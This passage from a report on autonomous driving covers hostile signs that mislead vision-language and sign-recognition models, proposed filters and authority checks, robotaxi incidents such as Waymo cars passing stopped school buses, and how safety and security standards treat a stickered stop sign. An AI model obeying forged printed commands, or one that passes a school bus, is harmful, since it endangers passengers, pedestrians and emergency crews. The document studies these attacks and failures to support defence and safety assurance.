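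Some models ignore useful notices even without a filter. In a comparison of seven models, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text but only 3.7 percent of the useful notices, although it was good at reading text in pictures. A car using such a model might resist a stranger's placard but also drive past a "Road Closed" sign, as an unprotected model did in a trial on an edited street scene. Tests that use only hostile signs would make this behaviour look like good security.

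*Devil in the Lens* (2026), a paper on wearable cameras, proposes avoiding the problem by blurring only the text that looks risky, but acknowledges that too much blurring can remove useful information. Chang's team instead calls the model three times, first to list all the text and symbols in the scene, then to judge whether to follow them, and finally to make the plan. In the image-editing tests, this reduced obedience to plain misleading commands to 1.1 percent and raised obedience to legitimate notices to 99 percent.

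Even at 99 percent, a fleet that passed 10,000 lawful notices would ignore 100 of them. If each of the three calls took half a second, a car at 50 km/h would also travel about 21 metres before the plan was ready. The researchers add that a hostile phrase can still influence the judging step after the first call copies it out as ordinary text, and that official-sounding wording may help an attack succeed.

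A deeper limitation of the judging step is that it doesn't consider whether a sign is authorized. Chang's team calls any sign helpful if following it leads to a safe plan. A forged "Road Closed" sign could easily pass that test, and the system would then set aside the passenger's destination to follow it. One car would make a needless detour, but a few such signs could obstruct a whole fleet.

### Telling authority from wording

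Restricting the vocabulary that reaches the language model can limit which printed commands it receives. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) uses a separate recogniser to detect stop signs, yield signs and three speed limits, and passes each one on as a set phrase. An attacker can't use the recogniser to introduce "turn left" because it has no such phrase. This protection works only if the language model doesn't also receive the camera image. The recogniser also can't pass on unusual messages, such as one about a closed lane, which are the kind that make a language model useful.

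Checking a sign's form would let a car accept a wider variety of signs. *SignReasoner* (2026) teaches a model to break complicated traffic signs into standard functional parts, so a car might use this method to reject text that isn't structured like an official sign. So far, the method has been limited to cropped pictures of Chinese signs. Such a check would also accept a careful copy of an official sign, and might reject a police officer's handwritten notice.

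The work-zone system combines detected objects and the wider scene into a confidence score, and treats an area as roadworks only when the score reaches 0.70. If it accepted temporary speed limits only after identifying roadworks this way, one printed number on an otherwise normal street would not be enough to change the limit it follows. An attacker could add stolen cones, but this would require more equipment and be easier to notice.

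Confirmation from the body that issued the instruction would be better still. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) recommends giving cars authoritative, machine-readable descriptions of temporary road changes. A car could then check a closure sign against the highway authority's record. But Burbano's team points out that authentication assumes a known set of trusted parties, which a public street doesn't have. An officer who has just arrived at a crash can't be expected to publish a data file before stopping traffic, so a car can't treat every unlisted instruction as false.

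*When Stopping Fails* also argues that a car should pass any uncertainty about a person's authority to its planning software, which could then weigh that uncertainty against the harm of obeying wrongly. The car would need little proof to obey a doubtful sign to slow down gently, but much more to cross a red light, such as a recognised officer and a visibly clear junction. This would make the most dangerous commands the hardest to forge, though people could still delay cars with false warnings. Burbano and colleagues similarly conclude that a system must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation, however clearly it can read the words.

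### What the safety-case patterns require

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two reusable templates for arguing that a language-model driver is safe. Its example is SimLingo, a research system that drives using cameras alone and accepts instructions in words. *SteerVLA* (2026) reports that SimLingo led the ranking for version 2.0 of a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, and that it was trained partly on counterfactual examples to improve how it follows language.

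The first pattern is for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the second is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first but be useless. Yu's team divides each claim by driving situation, such as crossing an intersection, changing lanes, overtaking or reversing. For each situation, a hazard analysis lists what could go wrong if the car obeyed a dangerous instruction. The team extended the usual method to also list what should happen after a safe instruction.

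The evidence for the smallest claims comes from the system's documentation. The procedure sets no minimum number of tests and no acceptable error rate, so two developers could follow it with very different amounts of evidence. The example also applies only to SimLingo in a simulator, where other vehicles and pedestrians, unlike an attacker, behave randomly.

The patterns cover instructions from the user but not yet hostile text on a sign, and Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial language to future work. A car that refuses a passenger's request to reverse into traffic might still obey the same words on a placard, because those words arrive through the camera.

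The two patterns could still form the basis of that argument, because they match the two errors that Chang's team measured. A developer could add one claim that the system rejects unauthorised signs and another that it accepts lawful temporary ones, and test both on the same version of the complete system. The developer should search for hostile signs that work against that version, as in the CHAI experiments, because signs designed for another model may make the system look safer than it is. The lawful signs should include handwritten notices and message boards, which a cautious filter is most likely to discard.

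## Dark signals, cones and school buses: what robotaxis have met in service

Researchers have mostly tested their attacks on closed roads, in simulators or with recorded data. On public roads, robotaxis have had much more trouble with genuine cues, such as traffic lights without power and school buses with their stop arms out, than with forged ones. Documented deliberate interference has been crude, and nearly all of it made cars stop.

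### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But sometimes a car asks for remote assistance, meaning information or advice from a person elsewhere, and waits at the junction until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

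They worked for the first few hours of this outage too. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended the service about ten minutes later and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

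The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area, a number that Waymo at first kept confidential. After more than 96 percent of those stops, the car drove on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at least 63 according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA.

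SFCTA also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Only 829 cars were in the area, so that figure almost certainly counts stops rather than cars, with some cars stopping more than once. Waymo points out that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate at dark signals.

Waymo told the commission that it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved. But the city's SFCTA reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined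 to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

### Why the requests piled up

A remote-assistance team can work well for years and then fail within minutes, because a queue behaves very differently on either side of the team's capacity:

growth of the queue per minute = requests per minute − (staff ÷ minutes per request)

Suppose 40 people each need half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. Cars seldom wait long if 75 requests arrive each minute, but at 100 a minute the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait almost four minutes.

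Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the power cut, or roughly 36 for each person, but the published numbers don't fully explain the overload. The 7,000 crossings, spread over the eleven hours from noon, come to fewer than 11 a minute. Even if every crossing had prompted a request, 70 people would have had more than six minutes for each.

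The evening peak must therefore have been far above the average, or the answers took a long time, or many requests came from cars stuck for other reasons. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or the time its staff needed. CBS News reported another possible cause, which is that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with Waymo. In its explanation to the commission, Waymo attributed the problem to the volume of requests and didn't mention the network. It is still unclear which of these mattered most, and the remedies differ, since extra staff can't help a car that has no connection.

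A waiting robotaxi can also delay others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, the car at the head of a jam may have to wait behind requests from the cars it is holding up.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this did not appear to be a software failure in the cars but an "operational management failure". That distinction helps in deciding what to repair, but it is less useful for a safety case, which has to cover the car, the remote staff and the rule for when the car contacts them, because all three affect a passenger or an ambulance crew at once.

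Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a region as having no power, and cars there need fewer confirmations because they should expect dark signals. These changes seem sensible for the next power cut. They do little for a single signal that has failed on an ordinary day or that somebody has covered, and they don't address other causes of many cars stopping at once.

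After Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for rules on robotaxis during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city again after several of its cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

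### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. The buses' signals were present and correct, so these failures count toward *m*, the chance that a car disobeys such a signal.

The cause was a conflict between two reasonable rules, to wait for a school bus and to keep out of its way. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American vehicle-safety regulator, describes how the conflict arose. Waymo's cars had long had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do.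 A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was impeding the bus and drive on to clear the way. Testing whether the cameras could recognise a stop arm would not have revealed this fault.

The first known case happened on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. The formal recall followed in December. It covered 3,067 cars and listed 12 police citations and no collisions.

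NHTSA had already opened an investigation on 17 October, after a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta went around a stopped school bus, passing students on one side and the extended stop arm on the other. NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, since Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused, saying that its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses.

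*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Austin's count of violations had risen to 24 by January 2026. One of the new cases had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students, then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

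That account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board. Nobody has yet explained why the agent got it wrong. In effect, the remote answer was a false cue, and the car followed it despite the flashing lights in front of it.

Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. That gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers, but proving it would require knowing how many stopped buses its cars met, which the recall report doesn't give. Drivers who ignore a bus's flashing lights are also a poor standard for a self-driving car, especially one that had already stopped.

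NHTSA is still investigating whether Waymo's recall worked, through a recall query it opened in November 2026 that covers 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. But citations are an incomplete measure, because the first known case in 2025 did not lead to one and Waymo found it only through its own monitoring. The NTSB has not yet published its final findings.

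### Closed freeway lanes

Roadworks exposed a similar weakness. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because, according to NHTSA, their software might let them enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. The company had already restricted freeway driving. It began updating the cars on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June.

On 17 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said the order followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. A software remedy had not ended the construction-zone problem, as had also happened with the school buses.

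A developer can protect a car against stray or stolen cones by requiring more evidence before the car treats a lane as closed, but this also makes the car more likely to drive into a lane that really is closed, with people working in it.

### Cones, crowds and pranks

In July 2023 an anonymous activist group called Safe Street Rebel began disabling robotaxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on them. A car with a cone on it stopped, turned on its hazard lights and stayed put until somebody removed the cone. The protesters targeted both Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and complained that the cars obstructed buses and emergency vehicles. Waymo called the protest vandalism. State regulators still allowed both companies to expand their paid services in August.

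The method needed no knowledge of machine learning. A cone is a real object that normally stands on the road, and a cautious car waits when something is directly in its way. This cone stayed in the way because it was sitting on the car. A human driver would have got out and removed it, so the developers could hardly argue that a person would have been fooled too.

People can also stop a car by standing in front of it. In September 2024 two men stood in front of a Waymo car in San Francisco and asked the woman inside for her phone number, and the car stayed where it was. It had correctly detected people in its way. The men were relying on the car not to drive at them, a behavior no developer would want to remove.

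The closest case to a forged sign in the public record is a 2024 video that appears to show a Waymo car stopping for a man in a T-shirt printed with a stop sign. He was standing at the roadside, so the car may have been giving way to a pedestrian. In a 2025 prank, about 50 people ordered Waymo cars to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at the same time, and the cars came. The prank involved no false road cues.

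Nobody has publicly traced a crash of a robotaxi in service to a deliberately false cue. The pranks and protests caused delays and blocked streets, but so far nobody has shown that anyone has successfully used a sticker, poster, projection or laser to mislead one of these cars on a public road.

This record should lower our estimate of how often such attacks happen today, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would work. Robotaxis still operate in only a few cities, few people have wanted to attack one with anything subtler than a traffic cone, and investigators may have overlooked those who did. We also can't use the record to estimate *f*, the failure rate at false signs, because nobody knows how many false signs the cars have passed.

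### When stopping is the hazard

When an ADS can't continue safely, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. For one car facing conflicting cues at a quiet junction, that is nearly always the right choice. Roughly, waiting is better than going when

chance of a crash if the car goes × harm of that crash > harm of standing still

The harm a stationary robotaxi does depends on how many others have stopped. One delays the drivers behind it by a minute or two. A hundred can block the routes an ambulance would use, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds frozen after an earthquake. The operator can tell how many of its cars have stopped, which a single car can't do with its own sensors, so the operator has good reason to adjust the threshold for the whole fleet during an emergency.

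Making cars bolder is also risky. In a blackout, other drivers improvise and pedestrians are harder to see, so crossing a junction becomes more dangerous just as waiting becomes more harmful. Where the street allows it, a better option is for the car to pull in before the junction, which is almost as safe as stopping in the middle of it and leaves the road open.

On 1 March 2026 a single stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and the ambulance had to reverse and take another route, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Emergency workers can switch off the driving system and move a car themselves, but San Francisco's officials object to providing roadside assistance for the companies. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports on proposed federal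 standards meant to keep robotaxis out of emergency workers' way.

A prankster can exploit a robotaxi's caution, because one cue that the car can't safely ignore is enough to make it stop. Making it hit someone would require defeating its sensors, map and planning together. Remote staff can release a single car quickly, but all the cars share the same staff, so interference in enough places at once could delay responses to cars that nobody has touched. The power cut caused such delays by accident. Causing them deliberately would take people in many parts of a city, which is harder to arrange than a prank but well within the ability of an organised protest.

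Experts disagree about whether robotaxis need more human help. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the government should regulate remote operations and require backup for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human interference would make the cars safer, and that they could have pulled over without a mobile connection if the rules had not required one.

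Cummings seems right that a company whose cars wait for human answers must be able to supply them in a crisis. But the school bus incident in Austin supports part of Riggs's view, because the car had stopped on its own and a person sent it on. Adding staff would shorten the queue without making each answer more reliable. One way to limit the damage from a wrong answer is to let a "no" from remote staff keep a car waiting but never, by itself, overrule a stop signal the car can still see.

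## Engineering standards applied to one altered stop sign

Suppose someone has put stickers on a stop sign. People still read it correctly, but a robotaxi's cameras do not recognise it, and the car drives into the junction without stopping, even though nobody has touched the car itself. Its developer may have followed as many as five engineering standards, which would treat this failure very differently. For each standard, the developer needs to know whether the altered sign is in scope, what analysis is required, and what evidence would be enough.

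Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Three of the five standards divide the subject by cause. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers the limits of a fault-free system, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, and UL 4600 covers the whole safety case.

### A missed sign without a fault

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which is protection against hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics or software, such as a loose camera connector. ISO (2022) explains in the introduction to ISO 21448 that ISO 26262 deals with departures from an intended function that is assumed to be safe. The stickers cause no malfunction, because the camera takes an accurate picture, the computer runs its program correctly, and the neural network's output follows from its training. *Safe and Secure Autonomy*, an article by UL, which sells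 safety consulting, also places wrong predictions by a fault-free model outside ISO 26262.

The standard's hazard analysis would still be partly relevant, because it starts from what the vehicle might do wrong. It would include "fails to stop at a junction" whatever the cause. The developer rates each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it, and worse ratings bring stricter development rules. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the UK Department for Transport, points out that this idea of control assumes a driver and needs adapting for automated vehicles. Nobody in a robotaxi can take over, so the control rating would be the worst possible.

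But the stricter rules are about faults. They might lead a developer to add a second computer in case the first one fails, but if both run the same network, both will misread the sign. The developer could have all the evidence ISO 26262 requires, and the robotaxi would still drive through the junction.

### Limits of a system that works as designed

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is freedom from unreasonable risk when nothing has broken but the system's design or perception falls short. Engineers applying the standard look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose an existing weakness in the system. One of ISO's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. Another is a system that can't handle an uncommon sign because the specification omits it.

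In this model, the stickers on the altered stop sign are the triggering condition, the network's sensitivity to them is the weakness, and driving through without stopping is the hazardous behaviour. The standard also distinguishes weaknesses that are dangerous alone from those that are dangerous only in combination with others. If the car stops at mapped stop signs, as in the Waymo patent, the camera's weakness alone causes a missed stop only where the map lacks the sign.

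Developers then sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether they are hazardous. For stop signs, the four groups might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A clean sign in daylight, which the car has read many times | A sticker pattern that has hidden the sign in the developer's own tests |
| Unknown | A kind of fading that nobody has tested but the car can read | A sticker pattern that nobody has tried and the car can't read |

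The developer deals with known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car drives, and also searches for unknown ones. Clause 10 of the standard covers evaluating known scenarios, and clause 11 covers evaluating unknown ones. Published attacks make the search easier. Once a developer has read about RP2, stickers on stop signs are a known scenario, and the developer can try the attack on the car.

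The evidence takes the form of targets, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a stated length. Meeting such targets is weak evidence of safety against an attacker. If a fleet encounters *N* stop signs without missing one, its miss rate is below about 3/*N* with 95 percent confidence, so three million signs without a miss support a rate below one in a million. This calculation assumes that future signs come from the same mix as past ones. That is reasonable for rust and snow, but an attacker who puts stickers on signs deliberately changes the mix.

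ISO 21448 is less clear about whether a deliberately altered sign belongs in the analysis. It excludes "cybersecurity threats" and feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while using driver assistance, but not use intended to cause harm. The person who put the stickers on the sign isn't using the car, so neither the rule on abuse nor the rule on misuse clearly applies.

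A table in the introduction to ISO 21448 assigns the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including "passive infrastructure", to that standard, and attacks on the vehicle's security vulnerabilities to the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. A stop sign is passive infrastructure, but putting stickers on it may also be an attack. ISO 21448 therefore covers a rusty sign that the cameras misread, while a sign with stickers may fall under ISO/SAE 21434, even though the car makes the same mistake.

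### A short threat analysis of the sign

*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) applies to the electronic systems of series-production vehicles. Its analysis covers one "item" at a time, which Clause 4 describes as all the electronic equipment and software in a vehicle that help perform a particular function, such as braking. A stop sign has no electronics and isn't in the vehicle, so it can't be part of the item. Even back-end servers, which exchange data with the car, are outside the scope, although developers may take them into account.

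Someone can attack the item by altering the sign. ISO/SAE defines an attack path as a set of deliberate actions that carry out a threat, and the definition doesn't require anyone to touch the vehicle. A weakness is any defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and it becomes a vulnerability when someone can exploit it as part of an attack. A network's sensitivity to stickers meets both definitions. The sign is part of the item's operational environment, and developers can place requirements on that environment.

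The draft standard *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE, 2020) lists the steps of a threat analysis in order in its table of contents. The developer identifies assets and threats, rates the impact, works out attack paths, rates their feasibility, determines the risk and decides what to do about it.

For the altered sign, the item is the function that recognises stop signs and makes the car stop. The asset is the list of signs that the function passes to the planning software, and the property to protect is the list's integrity. The threat is that someone alters a sign so that the function leaves it off the list. The damage is a collision with a cyclist or another car in the junction. The attack path is to find a pattern that makes this software miss the sign, put it on the sign and wait for a car.

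The ratings depend heavily on which car the attacker has in mind. These are illustrative, on a scale of low, medium and high:

| Target | Impact | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi whose map lists the sign | High | Low: the car may stop anyway | Medium |
| Robotaxi whose map lacks the sign | High | Medium: the software is hard to test in advance | High |
| Car with a driver, of a model known to be weak | Medium: the driver can brake | High: an attacker can rent one and test patterns | High |
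| Any car with a driver that happens to pass | Medium | Low: most patterns fail on most models | Low |

The last two feasibility ratings draw on Wang and colleagues' car-park tests. The robotaxi ratings are guesses, since nobody has published such a test on a robotaxi. The table suggests a remedy that doesn't change the network. If the operator adds new signs to its maps within a day, a robotaxi spends little time in the situation the second row describes.

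For comparison, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) rates an attack in which a sticker on a vehicle makes a network see an empty road. It gives the attack high impact, medium feasibility and high risk, with feasibility rated medium because the attacker needs to get physically close. That is reasonable for a vehicle, but a stop sign stands on a public street, where anyone can walk up to it at night. HORIBA, which owns HORIBA MIRA, writes in an article that attackers no longer need direct access to a vehicle to influence it, and gives stickers on road signs as an example.

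A security engineer could object to the whole analysis because the camera recorded the sign exactly as it was and nobody changed any data inside the car. On the usual understanding, the data's integrity is intact and only its interpretation is wrong. Pavlitska and colleagues avoid this objection by treating the network's behaviour and outputs as assets in their own right. The standard defines an asset as an object that has value or contributes to value, which allows this treatment but doesn't require it.

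If the developer accepts the analysis, the result goes into a cybersecurity case, a structured argument that the remaining risks are not unreasonable. The evidence could include penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attacks, here by driving the car past altered signs. But the developer may instead accept the risk and record why. A developer who rated the attack's feasibility as low because most patterns fail on most cars could complete the cybersecurity case without testing any altered signs.

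### What counts as robust

Of the three ISO documents on safety, ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, applies most directly to the altered sign. Its scope, as quoted by UL, includes undesired vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies" of the vehicle's AI elements. A sign recogniser's failure to detect a stop sign is such an insufficiency, regardless of who or what altered the sign.

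According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it also has the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning. It addresses lack of robustness, meaning that small changes in the input can change the output. It recommends robustness testing, redundancy and data augmentation, which adds altered examples to the training data. How much these measures help against stickers depends on how the developer implements them.

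Robustness tests often add blur, noise or rain to pictures. A network can pass every such test and still fail against a pattern designed to exploit its particular weaknesses. A useful test would have someone search for the pattern that the actual network handles worst. Augmentation, which adds altered pictures to the training data, has a similar limit, because it prepares the network for the kinds of pattern the developer thought to include.

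Redundancy helps only if the second source fails for different reasons than the first. A second network given the same picture may make the same mistake, since attacks can transfer from one model to another. A sticker on the sign can't affect a stored map, because the map doesn't depend on how the sign currently looks.

HORIBA MIRA's report recommends auditing training and test data for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and setting measurable requirements for robustness against variations in the operating environment. For stop signs, the auditor would have to decide whether deliberate alteration is one of those variations. If it isn't, a dataset can count as complete without any altered signs, and the network can meet every requirement without being tested on one.

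### UL 4600: an argument about the whole system

According to Underwriters Laboratories, the UL 4600 standard sets criteria for whether a safety case is acceptable but prescribes no overall design process. Developers have to keep a log of hazards, for example, but may use any reasonable method to find them. The standard's lists of prompts remind developers of topics to cover but are deliberately incomplete, so a developer can't excuse leaving stickers out of a safety case by saying that no prompt mentioned them.

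UL 4600 requires a security plan and includes some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles, but leaves most details of information security to others. It does cover foreseeable misuse, abuse and physical attacks, and gives damage to a sensor as an example of a physical attack. Altering a sign is an attack on the car's surroundings instead, but it would be strange to include a stone thrown at a camera and exclude stickers meant to mislead it. Pavlitska and colleagues also report that the standard specifically mentions the vulnerability of neural networks to adversarial attacks and requires rigorous justification for safety claims.

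The standard includes missing and damaged infrastructure in its scope by default. Its example is a fire scene with crowds in the road, hoses, damaged pavement and traffic signals without power, much like San Francisco during the power cut. A developer may assume an orderly road only by explicitly excluding disorderly ones in the safety case. Under the same approach, a developer who relies on stop signs being present and legible would have to write that down, where an assessor can question it. Excluding altered signs from the operational design domain would achieve little, as would excluding stolen ones.

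Chapter 16 deals with assumptions that turn out to be wrong in service. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Koopman and Kane require each indicator attached to a claim to have a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument. They add that some violations show up only in data from the whole fleet.

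For stop signs, an indicator could count how often the cameras miss a sign that is on the map. Suppose the cameras normally miss 60 mapped signs in every million passes and the threshold is 100. On a day with a million passes, an altered sign that 20 cars miss raises the count to 80, still under the threshold, even though the cameras missed that sign on all 20 passes. An indicator for altered signs therefore has to count misses by location as well as across the fleet. It still would not detect an altered sign that isn't on the map, and the car most needs its cameras for unmapped signs.

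### How the sign falls between two teams

Large developers usually have separate safety and security teams, each with its own standards and methods. The comparison below shows how each standard applies to the altered sign.

| Standard | Is the altered sign in scope? | Required analysis | Evidence that would close the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Only as a hazard, "fails to stop" | Hazard analysis of malfunctions | Tests showing that the car copes with faults |
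| ISO 21448 | Yes if the change is accidental, doubtful if deliberate | Triggering conditions; known and unknown scenarios | Tests and driving that meet the developer's targets |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | The sign is outside the item, but an attack through it can count | Threat analysis | A cybersecurity case, which may accept the risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, as an AI element's wrong output | Safety analysis of the AI element | Robustness tests and suitable data |
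| UL 4600 | Yes, on a natural reading | Any reasonable method, recorded in a safety case | A safety case that an independent assessor accepts |

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, so a safety engineer can pass the altered sign to the security team. A security engineer can pass it back, arguing that the sign isn't part of the item and that nobody has changed any data in the car. Each has read their own standard reasonably, but neither has tested the car on an altered sign.

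Even after a real event, the safety and security teams may not know which of them should handle it, because that depends on a stranger's intention, which neither the car nor the engineers can observe. Suppose a robotaxi misses a stop sign with stickers on it. If a teenager put them there as decoration, the safety team should treat them as a triggering condition. If someone chose them to mislead cars, the security team should treat the event as an attack.

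The two teams also measure risk differently, so neither team's rating can simply replace the other's. ISO 21448 combines the probability of harm with its severity, whereas ISO/SAE 21434 combines the impact of an attack with how easy it is to carry out. If an attack is easy but has never happened, a safety engineer who uses its observed frequency as the probability will put the risk at zero, even if the security team has rated it high.

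### Proposals to join the analyses

The standards suggest some coordination between safety and cybersecurity. ISO/SAE 21434 says that expertise from other disciplines can help analyze particular risks. It also refers to an earlier ISO technical report, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems*, which treats the two subjects together for Level 3 and 4 vehicles.

Pavlitska and colleagues propose a more specific procedure. The safety and security teams start from the same description of the system, a neural network that turns camera images into a list of objects and signs. For each limitation of the network, the safety team identifies hazards and the security team identifies threats, and the teams then compare the resulting goals. Lack of robustness appears in both analyses, because the same sensitivity can cause an accident or help an attacker. A security team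 that followed this procedure could no longer treat the sign recogniser as outside its scope.

The proposal takes its safety part from ISO 26262, whose hazard analysis is meant for malfunctions, but a misread sign usually isn't a malfunction. The triggering conditions of ISO 21448 would fit better. The ratings are also based on the researchers' own judgement rather than on tests on a car.

In *Combined Safety and Cybersecurity Testing Methodology*, Malayjerdi, Roberts and colleagues (2022) ran safety and cybersecurity test cases on a driving algorithm still in development, with feedback from its designer, and analysed the two sets of results together. For the altered sign, a developer using this method would drive the car along the same approach with a clean sign, a dirty one and one with stickers, to see how much of the failure was due to an attacker's choice of pattern.

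HORIBA MIRA's report for the UK government, prepared with the University of York and two other partners, concentrates on low-speed automated vehicles but considers how its findings extend to faster ones. It recommends that regulators examine how safety and security measures interact when they approve a vehicle. This includes checking that attackers can't disable the systems on which safety depends, and that safety mechanisms don't give attackers a way in. Sign memory is one such mechanism, because it makes appearing attacks easier.

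The report also contains a requirement that would nearly close the gap if regulators extended it. For every wireless input, the developer's safety case must explain why the loss, forgery, alteration or corruption of that input would not lead to a hazard. It must also cover at least two simultaneous faults, and causes that affect several inputs at once. The rule applies whether the cause is an accident or an attack, so the two teams would have no reason to disagree.

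The requirement would be harder to meet for stop signs, which aren't wireless inputs. A car can check the digital signature on a message, but a sign has none. The car can also notice that it has lost a wireless connection and stop safely, but it won't know it has missed a sign unless its map or another source contradicts the camera. Even so, the developer would have to explain how the car copes with a false sign. None of the three ISO standards that divide the subject by cause clearly requires that explanation.

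### Do the existing standards already cover it?

Defenders of the present standards can say that the documents are meant to be used together. ISO describes functional safety and SOTIF as complementary. ISO 21448 covers the vehicle's surroundings, ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network's wrong answer. Koopman, a principal contributor to UL 4600, describes it in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* as an umbrella framework for using the other standards to make the whole system safe. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes its safety case as covering the infrastructure as well as the vehicle.

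This reply is right about the text of the standards. Together they cover the altered sign several times over, and nothing in them prevents a proper analysis. They also describe some of the same defects. ISO/SAE 21434 lists a missing specification as a weakness, and an incomplete specification is one of the two kinds of shortcoming that ISO 21448 covers. A sixth standard about road signs would probably give teams another boundary to argue over.

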